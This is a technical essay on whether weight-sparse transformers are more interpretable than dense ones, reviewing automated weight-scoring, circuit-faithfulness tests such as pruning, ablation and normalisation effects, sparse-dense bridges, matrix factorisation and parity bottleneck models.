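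A more serious problem is that one weight in a dense model has very little effect. The total of s similar inputs grows only as √s, so one input is about a third of the total for a neuron with nine inputs, but only 3% for a neuron with 1,024. Deleting a single weight from a dense model may change the loss so little that rounding errors determine the score. In all four models, the effects of single weights ranged from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001, and the researchers treat the lowest part of that range as noise.

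Random sampling adds to the dense model's disadvantage. Sparse training keeps only the largest 2% or so of the weights, while a random sample from the dense twin consists mostly of weights that such training would have removed. If the two models have the same dimensions, the dense one contains about eight times as many robustly interpretable weights, because they make up 1.5% of all its weights, compared with 9.6% of the 2% that remain in the sparse one.

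Small effects on the loss do not seem to explain the whole difference in interpretability. Among weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001, between 20% and 30% were interpretable in the sparse models on new text, compared with 0–3% in the dense ones. But the dense models have very few weights with effects that large, and the Pythia sample had none. A better comparison would draw the dense sample from the twin's largest 2% of weights, or pair each sparse weight with a dense one of equal effect.

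Even that would not remove the dependence on axes. A dense model could have clear connections between concepts and still score close to zero because its concepts do not line up with its channels. Superposition also makes weights hard to read one at a time, because each polysemantic neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context, as Turner, Wu and Batson explain in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Either explanation could account for the low dense scores, and the pipeline cannot distinguish between them. Running it on a rotated copy of the sparse model would at least show how much of the sparse score depends on alignment with the channels.

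The programs can also examine only nearby tokens, and most check just one. They cannot test for meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the string circuit discourages the model from closing a string too early, and whether a string is still open depends on earlier tokens. The weight's best score was −0.98 with programs that could see only the current token, and 0.83 with programs that could look back up to eight tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound. It is unclear whether better programs would raise the rates more for sparse or for dense models.

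### Why a readable weight can come from a polysemantic channel

A passing score does not guarantee that a weight has only one use. The language model was instructed to write programs that covered the affected tokens, not elegant ones, and a program may just list tokens. One published example checks whether the token is "th", "ode" or "b". These fragments have no obvious connection, so a weight with three unrelated uses could pass. A weight could also pass if one use accounted for 80% of its net effect and a very different use accounted for the rest.

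Results about a weight do not carry over directly to its channel. A weight from a channel into a neuron matters only when the channel is active and the extra input changes the neuron's output. Suppose a channel has the value 1 at both digits and `import`, and a ReLU neuron reads it with a weight of 1. If the neuron's other inputs are positive at digits and strongly negative at `import`, the weight affects the neuron's output only at digits, even though the channel is active at both.

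| | At a digit | At `import` |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from the channel | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution from other inputs | 2 | −4 |
| Neuron's output with the weight | 3 | 0 |
| Neuron's output without the weight | 2 | 0 |

Deleting the weight changes the output only at digits. A program that detects digits would therefore get a perfect score, even though the channel is polysemantic. Weights that carry a neuron's output into the stream are even less informative about the channel, because they matter when that neuron is active, regardless of what other neurons write to the channel.

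Shared channels should still lower the scores somewhat. If a neuron could not suppress the unwanted concept, deleting the weight would change predictions in two unrelated situations, and it would be hard to write a short program that covers both. The higher scores in sparse models are therefore weak evidence that fewer concepts interfere at the neurons. They are stronger evidence that sparse training aligns the model's computation with individual channels and neurons, as the theory predicts.

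The same pipeline could test channels more directly. Researchers could compare the programs of all the weights that read one channel and count the unrelated ones. They could also fix the whole channel at its average value, instead of deleting one weight, and ask for a description of every place where predictions changed. The published study sampled weights from all the MLP layers and did not group them by channel.

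### Scores for whole units

The nearest thing to a direct comparison of units comes from work on sparse activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories. The models have dense weights, but in the main one only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at each token.

GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from each of several models, based on the passages that activated each neuron most. It then used each description to sort 20 new passages by whether they activated the neuron, which half of them did. The score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

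| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse activations | 8,192 | 0.866 |

This design separates the effects of width and activation sparsity, which comparisons of weight-sparse models usually do not. Making the dense model eight times wider raised the score by 0.06, and limiting its active neurons raised it by another 0.20. The larger gain from limiting activations strengthens the suspicion that activation sparsity also contributes to the readability of the weight-sparse models.

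Korznikov and colleagues also measured both concepts per unit and units per concept. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one sparse layer of 8,192. For each sparse neuron, they measured the average activity of each dense neuron when the sparse one was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of that activity. For each dense neuron, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the associated activity. The second number is about eight times the first, as expected when the dense layer has to represent eight times as many features as it has neurons. One dense neuron combined signals for body parts, for verbs after "they", for the words "again" and "in", and for expressions of time.

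None of these scores apply to the residual stream, which has only 256 channels in these models. Because the weights are dense, every active neuron can write to every channel, so each channel could still mix thousands of signals even if the neurons were almost perfectly monosemantic.

Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of language models, offers a viewer, made with OpenAI, for the weight-sparse Python model. It shows automatic labels for the MLP neurons and details of the residual channels they read and write, with a warning that the work is not yet fully validated. Labels alone would not provide a comparison with a dense model. Applying the sorting test to random residual channels in the two story models would be an easy first step, if researchers described positive and negative values separately and also tested random directions.

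## Tests of whether the extracted circuits are faithful

A small circuit with readable parts can still work differently from the model it came from. Gao and colleagues searched for the fewest nodes that could do a task, but their search did not require the nodes to work together as they do in the full model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori found circuits in sparse models that did not work the way the full models did. Labels based on a pruned circuit, including those for residual channels, are therefore unreliable until someone checks them in the full model.

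### How pruning can create a mechanism

Two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result. In the same way, a circuit that gives the right answers need not use the model's method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates the problem with a network that computes the absolute value of each input:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Olah trained one network to imitate another, with a penalty that favoured few active units, and repeated one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. The imitating network developed a unit that recognised this input and produced the whole answer at once. Using one unit instead of three lowered the penalty, but the original network does not treat that input differently from any other. Such units appeared only when he combined the penalty with repetition. Pruning on a narrow task is similar, since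 it penalises nodes and uses many nearly identical prompts.

Pruning cannot add units, but it can remove a unit that normally cancels another. Suppose two units affect how strongly a model prefers "is" to "when" as the next word:

| | After a male name | After a female name |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | +2 | −2 |
| Unit B | −2 | +2 |
| Full model (A and B) | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit with B fixed at its average of 0 | +2 | −2 |

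The full model has no preference, while the circuit predicts "is" after male names and "when" after female ones.

A two-layer model with 1,024 channels has 8,192 nodes just for reading and writing residual channels, so the search also has about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 30 of them. Drori cites earlier studies in which similar masks did well on image tasks even though the network's weights were random.

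### A replication on short stories

Drori trained three sparse models and a dense one on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** choose "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".
- **Indirect objects:** choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him".
- **Question marks:** end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

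At a given task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the pronoun and indirect-object tasks. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori kept only sentences that the dense model completed correctly with high confidence, which may have favoured the dense model.

This comparison is looser than the original. The dense model had 1.4 million weights, while the sparse models had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, and Drori did not try to match these numbers. The dense model also had only 128 channels, compared with 1,024 to 4,096 in the sparse models. The dense model's circuits usually contained more nodes even though far fewer were available, which supports the original finding. But as in the original comparison, width could explain part of the difference in circuit size.

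### A nonsense task

Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A typical prompt became "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the target word. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

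The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and its loss is well below the target of 0.15 that Gao and colleagues used. Finding a small circuit with a low loss therefore doesn't prove that a model performs the task at all.

The nonsense task relies on a distinction that the model does make. The nodes that detect a name's gender may be genuine, and pruning may have created only their influence on "is" and "when". Zhang found a similar limit in vision transformers. Masks could make a dense model treat images of one class as another, with 92.9% accuracy on new images. When Zhang relabelled images at random, leaving no rule to learn, accuracy was 52.5%, close to chance. Masks can therefore produce a simple rule that the model does not follow, but they cannot produce arbitrary behaviour.

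### Missing attention and changed meanings

One of Drori's circuits for the ordinary pronoun task leaves out an important attention pattern. In the full model, a head in layer 1 attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key channels, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its value channels are strongly active at names and almost inactive elsewhere. If the name is one of seven tokens, the last token receives a seventh of the name's signal, which can be enough to distinguish the genders.

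The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues traced by hand also relies on equal attention. They used this to predict correctly that the unpruned model would fail on long lists, so equal attention is not always an artifact of pruning.

Some nodes also changed their meaning. One node in an indirect-object circuit was negative at female names and near zero elsewhere. In the full model, the same node was positive at male names and near zero elsewhere. Drori does not explain the change, but removing a unit that responds to all names could produce it:

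| | Male name | Female name | Other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from a unit that detects female names | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Input from a unit that detects any name | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Node in the full model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Node after pruning removes the any-name unit | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In this example, the node distinguishes male from female names both before and after pruning. The label from the circuit would be wrong, but someone counting the node's concepts would still find one, the gender of a name.

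Two other changes were more serious. In the same kind of circuit, a node that one attention layer writes to the residual stream seemed to detect whether the first name was female, and it lowered the score of "him". In the full model, however, its value at the last token did not depend on the first name. In a question-mark circuit, a node that an MLP layer writes was negative on questions and near zero on other sentences, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. In both cases, the label from the circuit describes something that the node does not represent in the full model at the token where it affects the prediction.

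As discussed earlier, pruning can make a residual channel look monosemantic in a circuit by dropping its other inputs. These examples raise the further concern that even the one concept that remains may be a product of the pruning.

### Different answers on new prompts

For the indirect-object task, Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names had different genders. On all of these prompts, matching the gender of the first name and choosing the opposite gender to the second name both give the right answer. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

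| Prompt | Correct word | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged … | her | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, samuel urged … | him | him | her |

The full model, with 3,072 channels, was right on 89% of different-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts. It must therefore mostly use the first name, since the other rule would fail on every same-gender prompt.

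Drori ran the pruning 100 times, varying the starting mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct word a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had found the wrong rule. A researcher who ran the pruning only once could easily have described a rule that the model does not mainly follow.

The model may contain some mechanisms for both rules. These circuits would then describe a real but minor part of it. Either way, the result depends on chance. Zhang likewise compared two searches that used the same images in the same order. The circuits were about the same size, but only 65% of the nodes found in either circuit were in both.

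### Zero ablation

Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average activations. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits in Drori's models, although a commenter on Drori's post had generally found the opposite in other experiments.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. If a node's value is always close to 5, fixing it at its average changes almost nothing, but setting it to zero shifts the input of every unit that takes input from it. Zeroing the node then works like adding a new bias, and the search can combine many such biases to produce the required answer.

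Drori later thought that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues pruned with mean ablation, unlike the four tests, so their circuits may fail less often. But mean ablation can still produce an unfaithful circuit, as in the example with units A and B, where B was fixed at its average.

The average that replaces a node also depends on the text it is computed from. Suppose a node outside the circuit signals that a string is open. Its average over prompts about closing strings is close to its usual value for an open string, so the circuit still receives that information. Gao and colleagues averaged over general code instead, which removes most of that information. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examines three circuits from earlier research and finds that their faithfulness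 scores depend heavily on such details.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing each removed component with the constant that gives the lowest loss. This produced circuits that were smaller and had lower loss than those found by earlier methods. Drori's unfaithful circuits were also small and had low loss, so size and loss alone can't show that one kind of ablation is more faithful than another.

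### Rescaling by normalisation

Normalisation layers, which divide the residual stream by its root-mean-square size, can also make a circuit appear more faithful than it is. Suppose ten nodes each write 0.1 to the channel that favours the correct word, for a total of 1, and the stream's size is 2. Normalisation then gives the channel a value of 0.5. A circuit with only two of the ten nodes writes 0.2, but if removing the other nodes also shrinks the stream's size to 0.4, the normalised value is still 0.5, and the two nodes appear to have the same effect as all ten.

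Drori found that the residual stream entering the final normalisation layer was smaller in pruned models. Freezing the normalisation makes the circuit use the full model's scale, which prevents the extra amplification. In the example, the channel's value would be 0.2/2 = 0.1. With frozen normalisation, Drori's circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss.

Freezing the normalisation did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, circuits from the model with 3,072 channels did better with freezing, but those from the model with 1,024 did worse. Drori still considers freezing the right approach, and suggests the settings may have been unlucky for one model and lucky for the other. The 100 runs for each model shared one set of tuned settings, so they were not fully independent.

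In Zhang's vision transformers, freezing the normalisation lowered circuit accuracy by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model and 11.3 points in a model with 90% of its weights removed. Rescaling can therefore help circuits more in one model than in another, which could distort a comparison of circuit sizes.

Zhang also tried a milder restriction that stopped normalisation from amplifying signals more than it does in the full model. The pruned models' circuits were slightly larger than the dense model's with this limit and slightly smaller without it. These differences were at most about two percentage points of all the nodes, and most were within the margin of error. Effects of that size would not explain a 16-fold difference in circuit size, but the models in this experiment were made sparse only after training.

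### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that other researchers proposed in 2022. Causal scrubbing has two requirements. Suppose a circuit's description says that a channel represents the type of quotation mark:

1. Values with the same meaning must be interchangeable. Replacing the channel's value in one double-quoted string with its value in another should not affect performance.
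2. Nodes outside the circuit must not matter. Replacing any of them with its value on other training text should not affect performance either.

The circuits of Gao and colleagues do not meet this standard. They satisfy the first requirement on only some tasks. In early tests, the second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than the mean-ablation criterion.

The second requirement is especially relevant to shared channels. Suppose a neuron in the circuit reads concept A from a channel, and a layer outside the circuit writes 1 to the same channel for concept B on a tenth of tokens. Mean ablation fixes that write at 0.1, so the channel varies only with A. If the write were instead replaced with values from other text, it would be 1 a tenth of the time, and the neuron might respond to B as if it were A. Mean ablation can therefore hide effects of polysemanticity that the stricter test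 would reveal. Sharing may be one reason the circuits fail the stricter test, but a removed node may also have mattered for the task itself.

Mean ablation, which fixes nodes at their averages, can put a model in an unusual state. Gao and colleagues argue that this should harm performance much more often than it helps, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Their argument is reasonable for an arbitrary set of nodes, but less reassuring when a search chooses among many sets, because the search favours the rare sets for which ablation improves performance.

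Their other defence is the necessity test described earlier, in which disabling the circuit's nodes severely harmed the full model. This makes it unlikely that the circuits consist of irrelevant nodes, but it does not show that the nodes play the same role in the full model as in the circuit. For instance, if a model relied partly on the second name in the indirect-object task, disabling a circuit that used only that name could also harm the model.

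The researchers rejected a more lenient test, which replaces a removed node's value with its value on the other prompt in the pair. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts use the same variable name, so the test would leave the name intact and the circuit could omit the part of the model that copies it. Early experiments with this method gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

### Random and adversarial ablation

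A commenter on Drori's post, who works on splitting models' weights into parts, suggested a different test. Researchers choose which nodes to keep, and an adversary then removes some of the others and leaves the rest running, choosing them to make the loss as high as possible. If the other nodes don't matter, the loss should stay low whichever ones the adversary removes.

In the example with units A and B, the adversary would leave B running, and the circuit's preference for "is" would fall from 2 to 0. Removing a random subset would also expose the problem about half the time. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts. The commenter says this approach also removes the need to freeze the normalisation.

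In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built a criterion for faithfulness into a method that splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts. They call a set of parts mechanistically faithful if the important parts reproduce the output regardless of which other parts are present. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

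In a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say the adversary seemed important for identifying which parts affected the output. They think this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks, including those that use random ablations and those that simply remove as many nodes as possible. Gao and colleagues' pruning method is of the second kind. But the researchers tested their new method on a dense model, so their results do not show how many circuits from weight-sparse models would fail.

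### Evidence from pruned and complete models

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. This is a fair reading, because pruning can give an inaccurate picture of a model whether its channels are monosemantic or polysemantic.

The difference in circuit size between the sparse and dense models is now weaker evidence. The same search found the circuits in both models, so its flaws would explain the difference only if it found unfaithful circuits more easily in the sparse one. This is possible because the sparse model is wider, which gives the search more nodes to combine. Drori recommends finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then repeating the comparison.

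In one test, Drori measured the share of the full model's 20 or so most important nodes that appeared in the circuit. The share was low for every circuit examined. However, the missing nodes were often active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. They may only have kept the other activations in their normal range, so Drori did not consider the measure reliable.

The meanings of nodes in pruned circuits are also less certain. The results of rounding each node to two values are less certain too, because Gao and colleagues rounded the nodes inside these circuits. A label is better supported if it also fits the node's activations in the full model, as the label for layer 10's write to channel 83 did across general code.

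The kurtosis of the residual stream, the failures on long lists, and the excerpts for randomly chosen residual channels all come from complete models, so they do not depend on the mask. The automated tests of single weights do not depend on it either, because they leave the rest of the model running.

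## Carrying the results over to ordinary dense models

Almost everyone uses dense models, so the practical value of readable sparse ones depends on whether they can replace dense models or help explain them. Replacement is a distant prospect because weight-sparse transformers take, by Gao and colleagues' estimate, 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. To get around this, Gao and colleagues suggest extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding ways to train readable models with less compute. Researchers have tried both, but nobody has yet shown that either makes the residual channels of an ordinary model monosemantic.

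### Why scattered zeros are expensive

A modern GPU does most of its arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, they can do about 989 trillion operations a second at half precision, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

The blocks can be as large as 128 by 256. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered evenly, a block that size contains about 33 of them and more than 32,700 zeros, and the tensor cores multiply them all. The compute needed therefore depends on the total number of weights rather than on L0. At this sparsity, running a model with 10 million nonzero weights takes about as much compute as running a dense model with 10 billion weights.

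A program could skip the zeros by using the slower part of the chip, where each useful multiplication takes at least 16 times as long as in a dense model. Even if the program kept that part fully busy, it would finish sooner only when fewer than about one weight in 16 was nonzero. But it also has to fetch weights from scattered places in memory, and Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros was faster only when fewer than about one weight in 100 was nonzero. They argue that new hardware would not close the gap completely, because a chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit needs extra space for wiring.

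Work on compressing models has run into the same problem. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on a small Nvidia GPU, matrices with the most fine-grained patterns of zeros ran slower than dense matrices even after most of the weights were removed. With half the weights removed, a standard sparse format took 1.5 times as much memory as the dense matrix, because it has to record the position of each remaining weight. If a weight takes 16 bits and its position another 32, for example, each remaining weight takes three times the space. If only one weight in 1,000 remained, memory would no longer be a problem, but speed would still be one.

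Regular patterns of zeros are easier to exploit. Some tensor cores can skip zeros if every group of four weights contains at least two zeros, but this at most doubles the speed. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) introduces GPU programs that speed up both training and inference, but they exploit inactive units rather than zero weights.

Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. A weight that is zero can become nonzero again, so each step needs the gradient of every weight. Calculating these gradients means multiplying two dense matrices. Only a few of the gradients affect the model, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Gao and colleagues think approximations could help. They kept their code simple enough for quick experiments instead of rebuilding it around sparse arithmetic.

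These drawbacks help to explain why the models are still small. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still called it a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability, and no much larger weight-sparse transformer seems to have appeared by early December. Gao and colleagues hope to eventually build a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion weights.

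### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model beside it and connect the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that estimates the sparse model's residual stream by multiplying the dense model's stream by a matrix and keeping only the largest values. Its decoder estimates the dense stream by multiplying the sparse one by another matrix.

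Suppose the dense stream has two channels and represents the type of quotation mark along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder can take the dot product with this direction and put the result in a single sparse channel, so a dense stream of (3, 4) becomes 5. The decoder multiplies 5 by (0.6, 0.8) to recover (3, 4). The quotation mark type occupies one channel in the sparse model and two in the dense model.

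A bridge therefore has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's residual channels as its features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can learn any features that help reconstruct the activations, but a bridge's features must also be ones that the sparse model's layers can compute with.

Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse streams before layer i (counting attention and MLP layers separately), and let fᵢ and gᵢ be the encoder and decoder there. Let y be the dense model's prediction. Training minimises the usual next-token loss plus three terms, each summed over the bridges:

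1. NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ), the normalised squared error of the translation in each direction.
2. KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ))), where Sᵢ stands for the rest of the sparse model from layer i onwards. This term is small if the sparse model can take over from the dense one at layer i and still make the dense model's prediction.
3. KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ))), where Dᵢ is the rest of the dense model. This term tests the opposite switch, from sparse to dense.

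Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP layers in total, so two such models can be mixed in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The last two terms cover only the mixtures with a single switch between the models, which takes 16 runs here.

### Two steering tests

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in a sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. At each token, they subtracted the channel's value on the actual prompt from its value on a contrasting prompt. They multiplied this difference by the channel's direction in the dense model, after correcting for the different scales of the two streams, and added a fraction of the result to the dense activations. In the two-channel example, changing the sparse channel from 1 to −1 would add −2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6) to the dense stream.

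The first test used a channel just before the last attention layer of a four-layer sparse model, which classified quotation marks. The prompt contained a double-quoted string. When the researchers moved the channel towards its value for a single-quoted string, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

In the second test, a model had to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. The researchers used another sparse model, bridged to the same dense one, and chose a channel that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. Given code ending in `return True`, they moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. They describe this as consistent with partially editing the dense model's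 representation.

These tests show that a readable channel in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that affects the dense model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the two models compute the behaviour in the same way. The third loss term trains the decoder to produce dense activations that lead to the right predictions, so a sparse channel that controls a prediction should usually translate into a dense direction that controls it too, even though the dense model could have calculated the type of quotation mark differently in its earlier layers.

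The researchers ran only two tests and chose both channels by hand. They do not report whether coupling a sparse model to a dense one makes its channels harder to interpret. The circuit for quotation marks did resemble the one they had traced in a sparse model without this coupling, which is encouraging for at least one simple task.

### Factoring a trained matrix into two sparse ones

Bridges still require someone to train a sparse model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid this by working directly on the weights of a trained model. They replace a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, chosen to minimise

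E‖hW − hAB‖² subject to ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K,

where h is an input to the matrix on sample text and K is the number of nonzero weights allowed. The method updates A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and repeats.

Two sparse matrices can have a dense product. For example, some 16-by-16 matrices whose 256 entries are all nonzero are exactly the product of two matrices with 64 nonzero entries each. Every input still reaches every output through one of 16 intermediate units, each of which reads four inputs and writes to four outputs. Most trained matrices have no exact factorisation of this kind, so the method has to approximate them.

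Researchers then try to interpret the intermediate units. Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small, in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, and in Qwen3.5-27B. They compared the results mainly with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. For GPT-2 Small, the factorisation needed 16,384 tokens, less than 1% of the 2 million used to train the transcoders, and raised the loss by about 0.001. For Qwen3.5-27B, it needed 2,048 tokens, compared with at least 67 million for the transcoders.

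The resulting circuits also had fewer connections than transcoder circuits that performed the tasks equally well. Part of this advantage comes from the design, since the units have sparse connections and transcoder features do not. With the GPT-2 settings, an average unit reads about 1,344 of the layer's 3,072 neurons and writes to about 192 of the 768 residual channels, which is not very sparse by the standards of Gao and colleagues.

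In a larger test, the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. They compared the result with a model of the same dimensions that they trained with sparse weights from the start.

| | Tokens used | Nonzero weights in the layers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored GPT-2 | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Factored GPT-2, after tuning the nonzero weights | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
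| Sparse training from the start | 2.9 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The token counts leave out the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Someone who already has a dense model does save tokens, but this does not show that a sparse model can learn from less text.

The two models had circuits of broadly similar size on two of the four tasks. On the other two, which involved indirect objects and the documentation of Python functions, disabling the units chosen from the sparsely trained model barely hurt performance or even improved it. Disabling the units chosen from the factored model hurt performance on all four tasks.

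This is a poor test of the models described earlier, because the sparsely trained model differed from them in several ways. Yan and colleagues switched off activation sparsity and used LayerNorm, and almost a third of the weights in the layers were nonzero, compared with as few as one in 1,000 in the earlier models. They also evaluated the model partway through its planned training, while it was still becoming sparser. They searched for circuits only among its MLP neurons, whereas the factored model also had units in its attention matrices. This choice alone might explain the failure on the indirect-object task, which relies heavily on attention.

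The method's main limitation for the residual stream is that it creates new units and leaves the old channels in place. Replacing a single matrix almost exactly leaves every residual channel with almost the same values, so each channel carries the same concepts as before. The new units may not be monosemantic either. Each matrix in GPT-2 gets no more of them than the model has residual channels, and Yan and colleagues caution against treating every unit as monosemantic. Of the six units they examined from a circuit that compares numbers, four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements.

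The method could still help test whether a dense model's connections align more closely with individual residual channels than with random directions. Researchers could rotate GPT-2's residual stream without changing its behaviour, factor the matrices again, and compare the errors at the same K. A much smaller error with the original axes would indicate closer alignment with the channels. The study's control with random axes rotated the intermediate units instead, so it does not answer this question.

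### Parity bottlenecks

The second workaround is to train a different kind of interpretable model, with sparse activations and dense weights, as Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) do in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Before each MLP layer, their model translates the residual stream into a few active features from a large dictionary and passes only those features to the MLP. The features are therefore part of the model's computation, unlike those of a sparse autoencoder trained afterwards.

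A large dictionary would normally take up a lot of memory. Mack and colleagues avoid this by calculating each feature's direction from its number when they need it. In a stream of d channels, every entry of the direction is 1/√d or −1/√d. The sign depends on whether a chosen subset of the binary digits in the feature's number contains an even or odd number of ones.

With four channels, for example, the subsets could be no digits, the last digit, the first digit and both digits. Feature 2 is 10 in binary, so its four counts are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and its direction is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Feature 1 is 01, and its direction is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). These two directions are at right angles. In a stream of 1,024 channels, the method can produce about a million directions, and the dot product of any two is at most about 0.06. Searching through a hierarchy of features avoids scoring them all.

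The researchers trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion weights. They estimate that training these took 8 to 14 times as much computing time as training equally good dense models. The simpler of the two larger designs needed 6.7 times as many tokens and took 1.22 times as long per token, which multiplies to about 8. However, the dense models were the same size as the sparse ones and stopped training early. A smaller dense model might have reached the same loss in less computing time, so the true overhead could be larger, though it is probably still far below that of weight sparsity.

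The parity features had mixed results compared with sparse autoencoders trained on the dense models. They predicted known properties of the text better, and changing a model's answer on three tasks required editing fewer of them. They also showed almost no feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific one activates instead. But automatic descriptions fitted them less well, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

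In this design, the first d features in the dictionary are the channels themselves, but each of the remaining features adds to or subtracts from every channel. A concept represented by one of these remaining features is spread over all the channels, and each channel combines all such features that are active. The features can therefore be fairly interpretable while the channels stay highly polysemantic.

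Mack and colleagues select features by absolute value, and they found that the positive and negative values of a feature usually stood for unrelated concepts. They therefore had to count each feature as two before interpreting it. This finding bears more directly on weight-sparse models than the study's others, because weight sparsity does little to prevent this kind of sharing in residual channels. But the parity models have dense weights, so the finding does not prove that weight-sparse models behave the same way.

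### Do sparse and dense models compute alike?

Bridges would be more informative if sparse and dense models tended to solve problems in the same way. Gao and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that they do. The token-by-token losses of a sparse and a dense model had a correlation of 0.93, almost as high as the correlation between two dense models.

A high correlation between the two models' losses is hard to avoid, because some tokens are difficult for any model. For example, the name of a new variable is harder to predict than the colon after `else`. Suppose each model's loss on a token is the sum of a difficulty shared by all models and an independent part, and that the independent parts have equal variance. The correlation is then the fraction of the variance that comes from shared difficulty, so a correlation of 0.93 would leave only 7% for the independent part. A sharper test would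 subtract the average loss of several other models from each model's loss on each token, then correlate the remainders.

Even a perfect correlation would only show that the same tokens are hard for both models, not that the models process them in the same way. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) gives an example of two models with similar loss that work very differently. It describes a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to use as few connections between tokens as possible while keeping its loss close to the original. The average attention head ended up using 0.22% of its possible connections, and the loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. On a task that required copying a letter, 9 attention heads accounted for 90% of the new model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original.

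The other 52 heads may have been redundant, in which case the smaller circuit could be a cleaner version of the original mechanism. Or fine-tuning may have moved the computation into different heads. The loss cannot distinguish these possibilities, even though the sparse model started from the dense model's own weights. A sparse model trained from scratch has even more freedom to find another method. (The experiment limited attention between tokens rather than the number of nonzero weights, so it says little about residual channels.)

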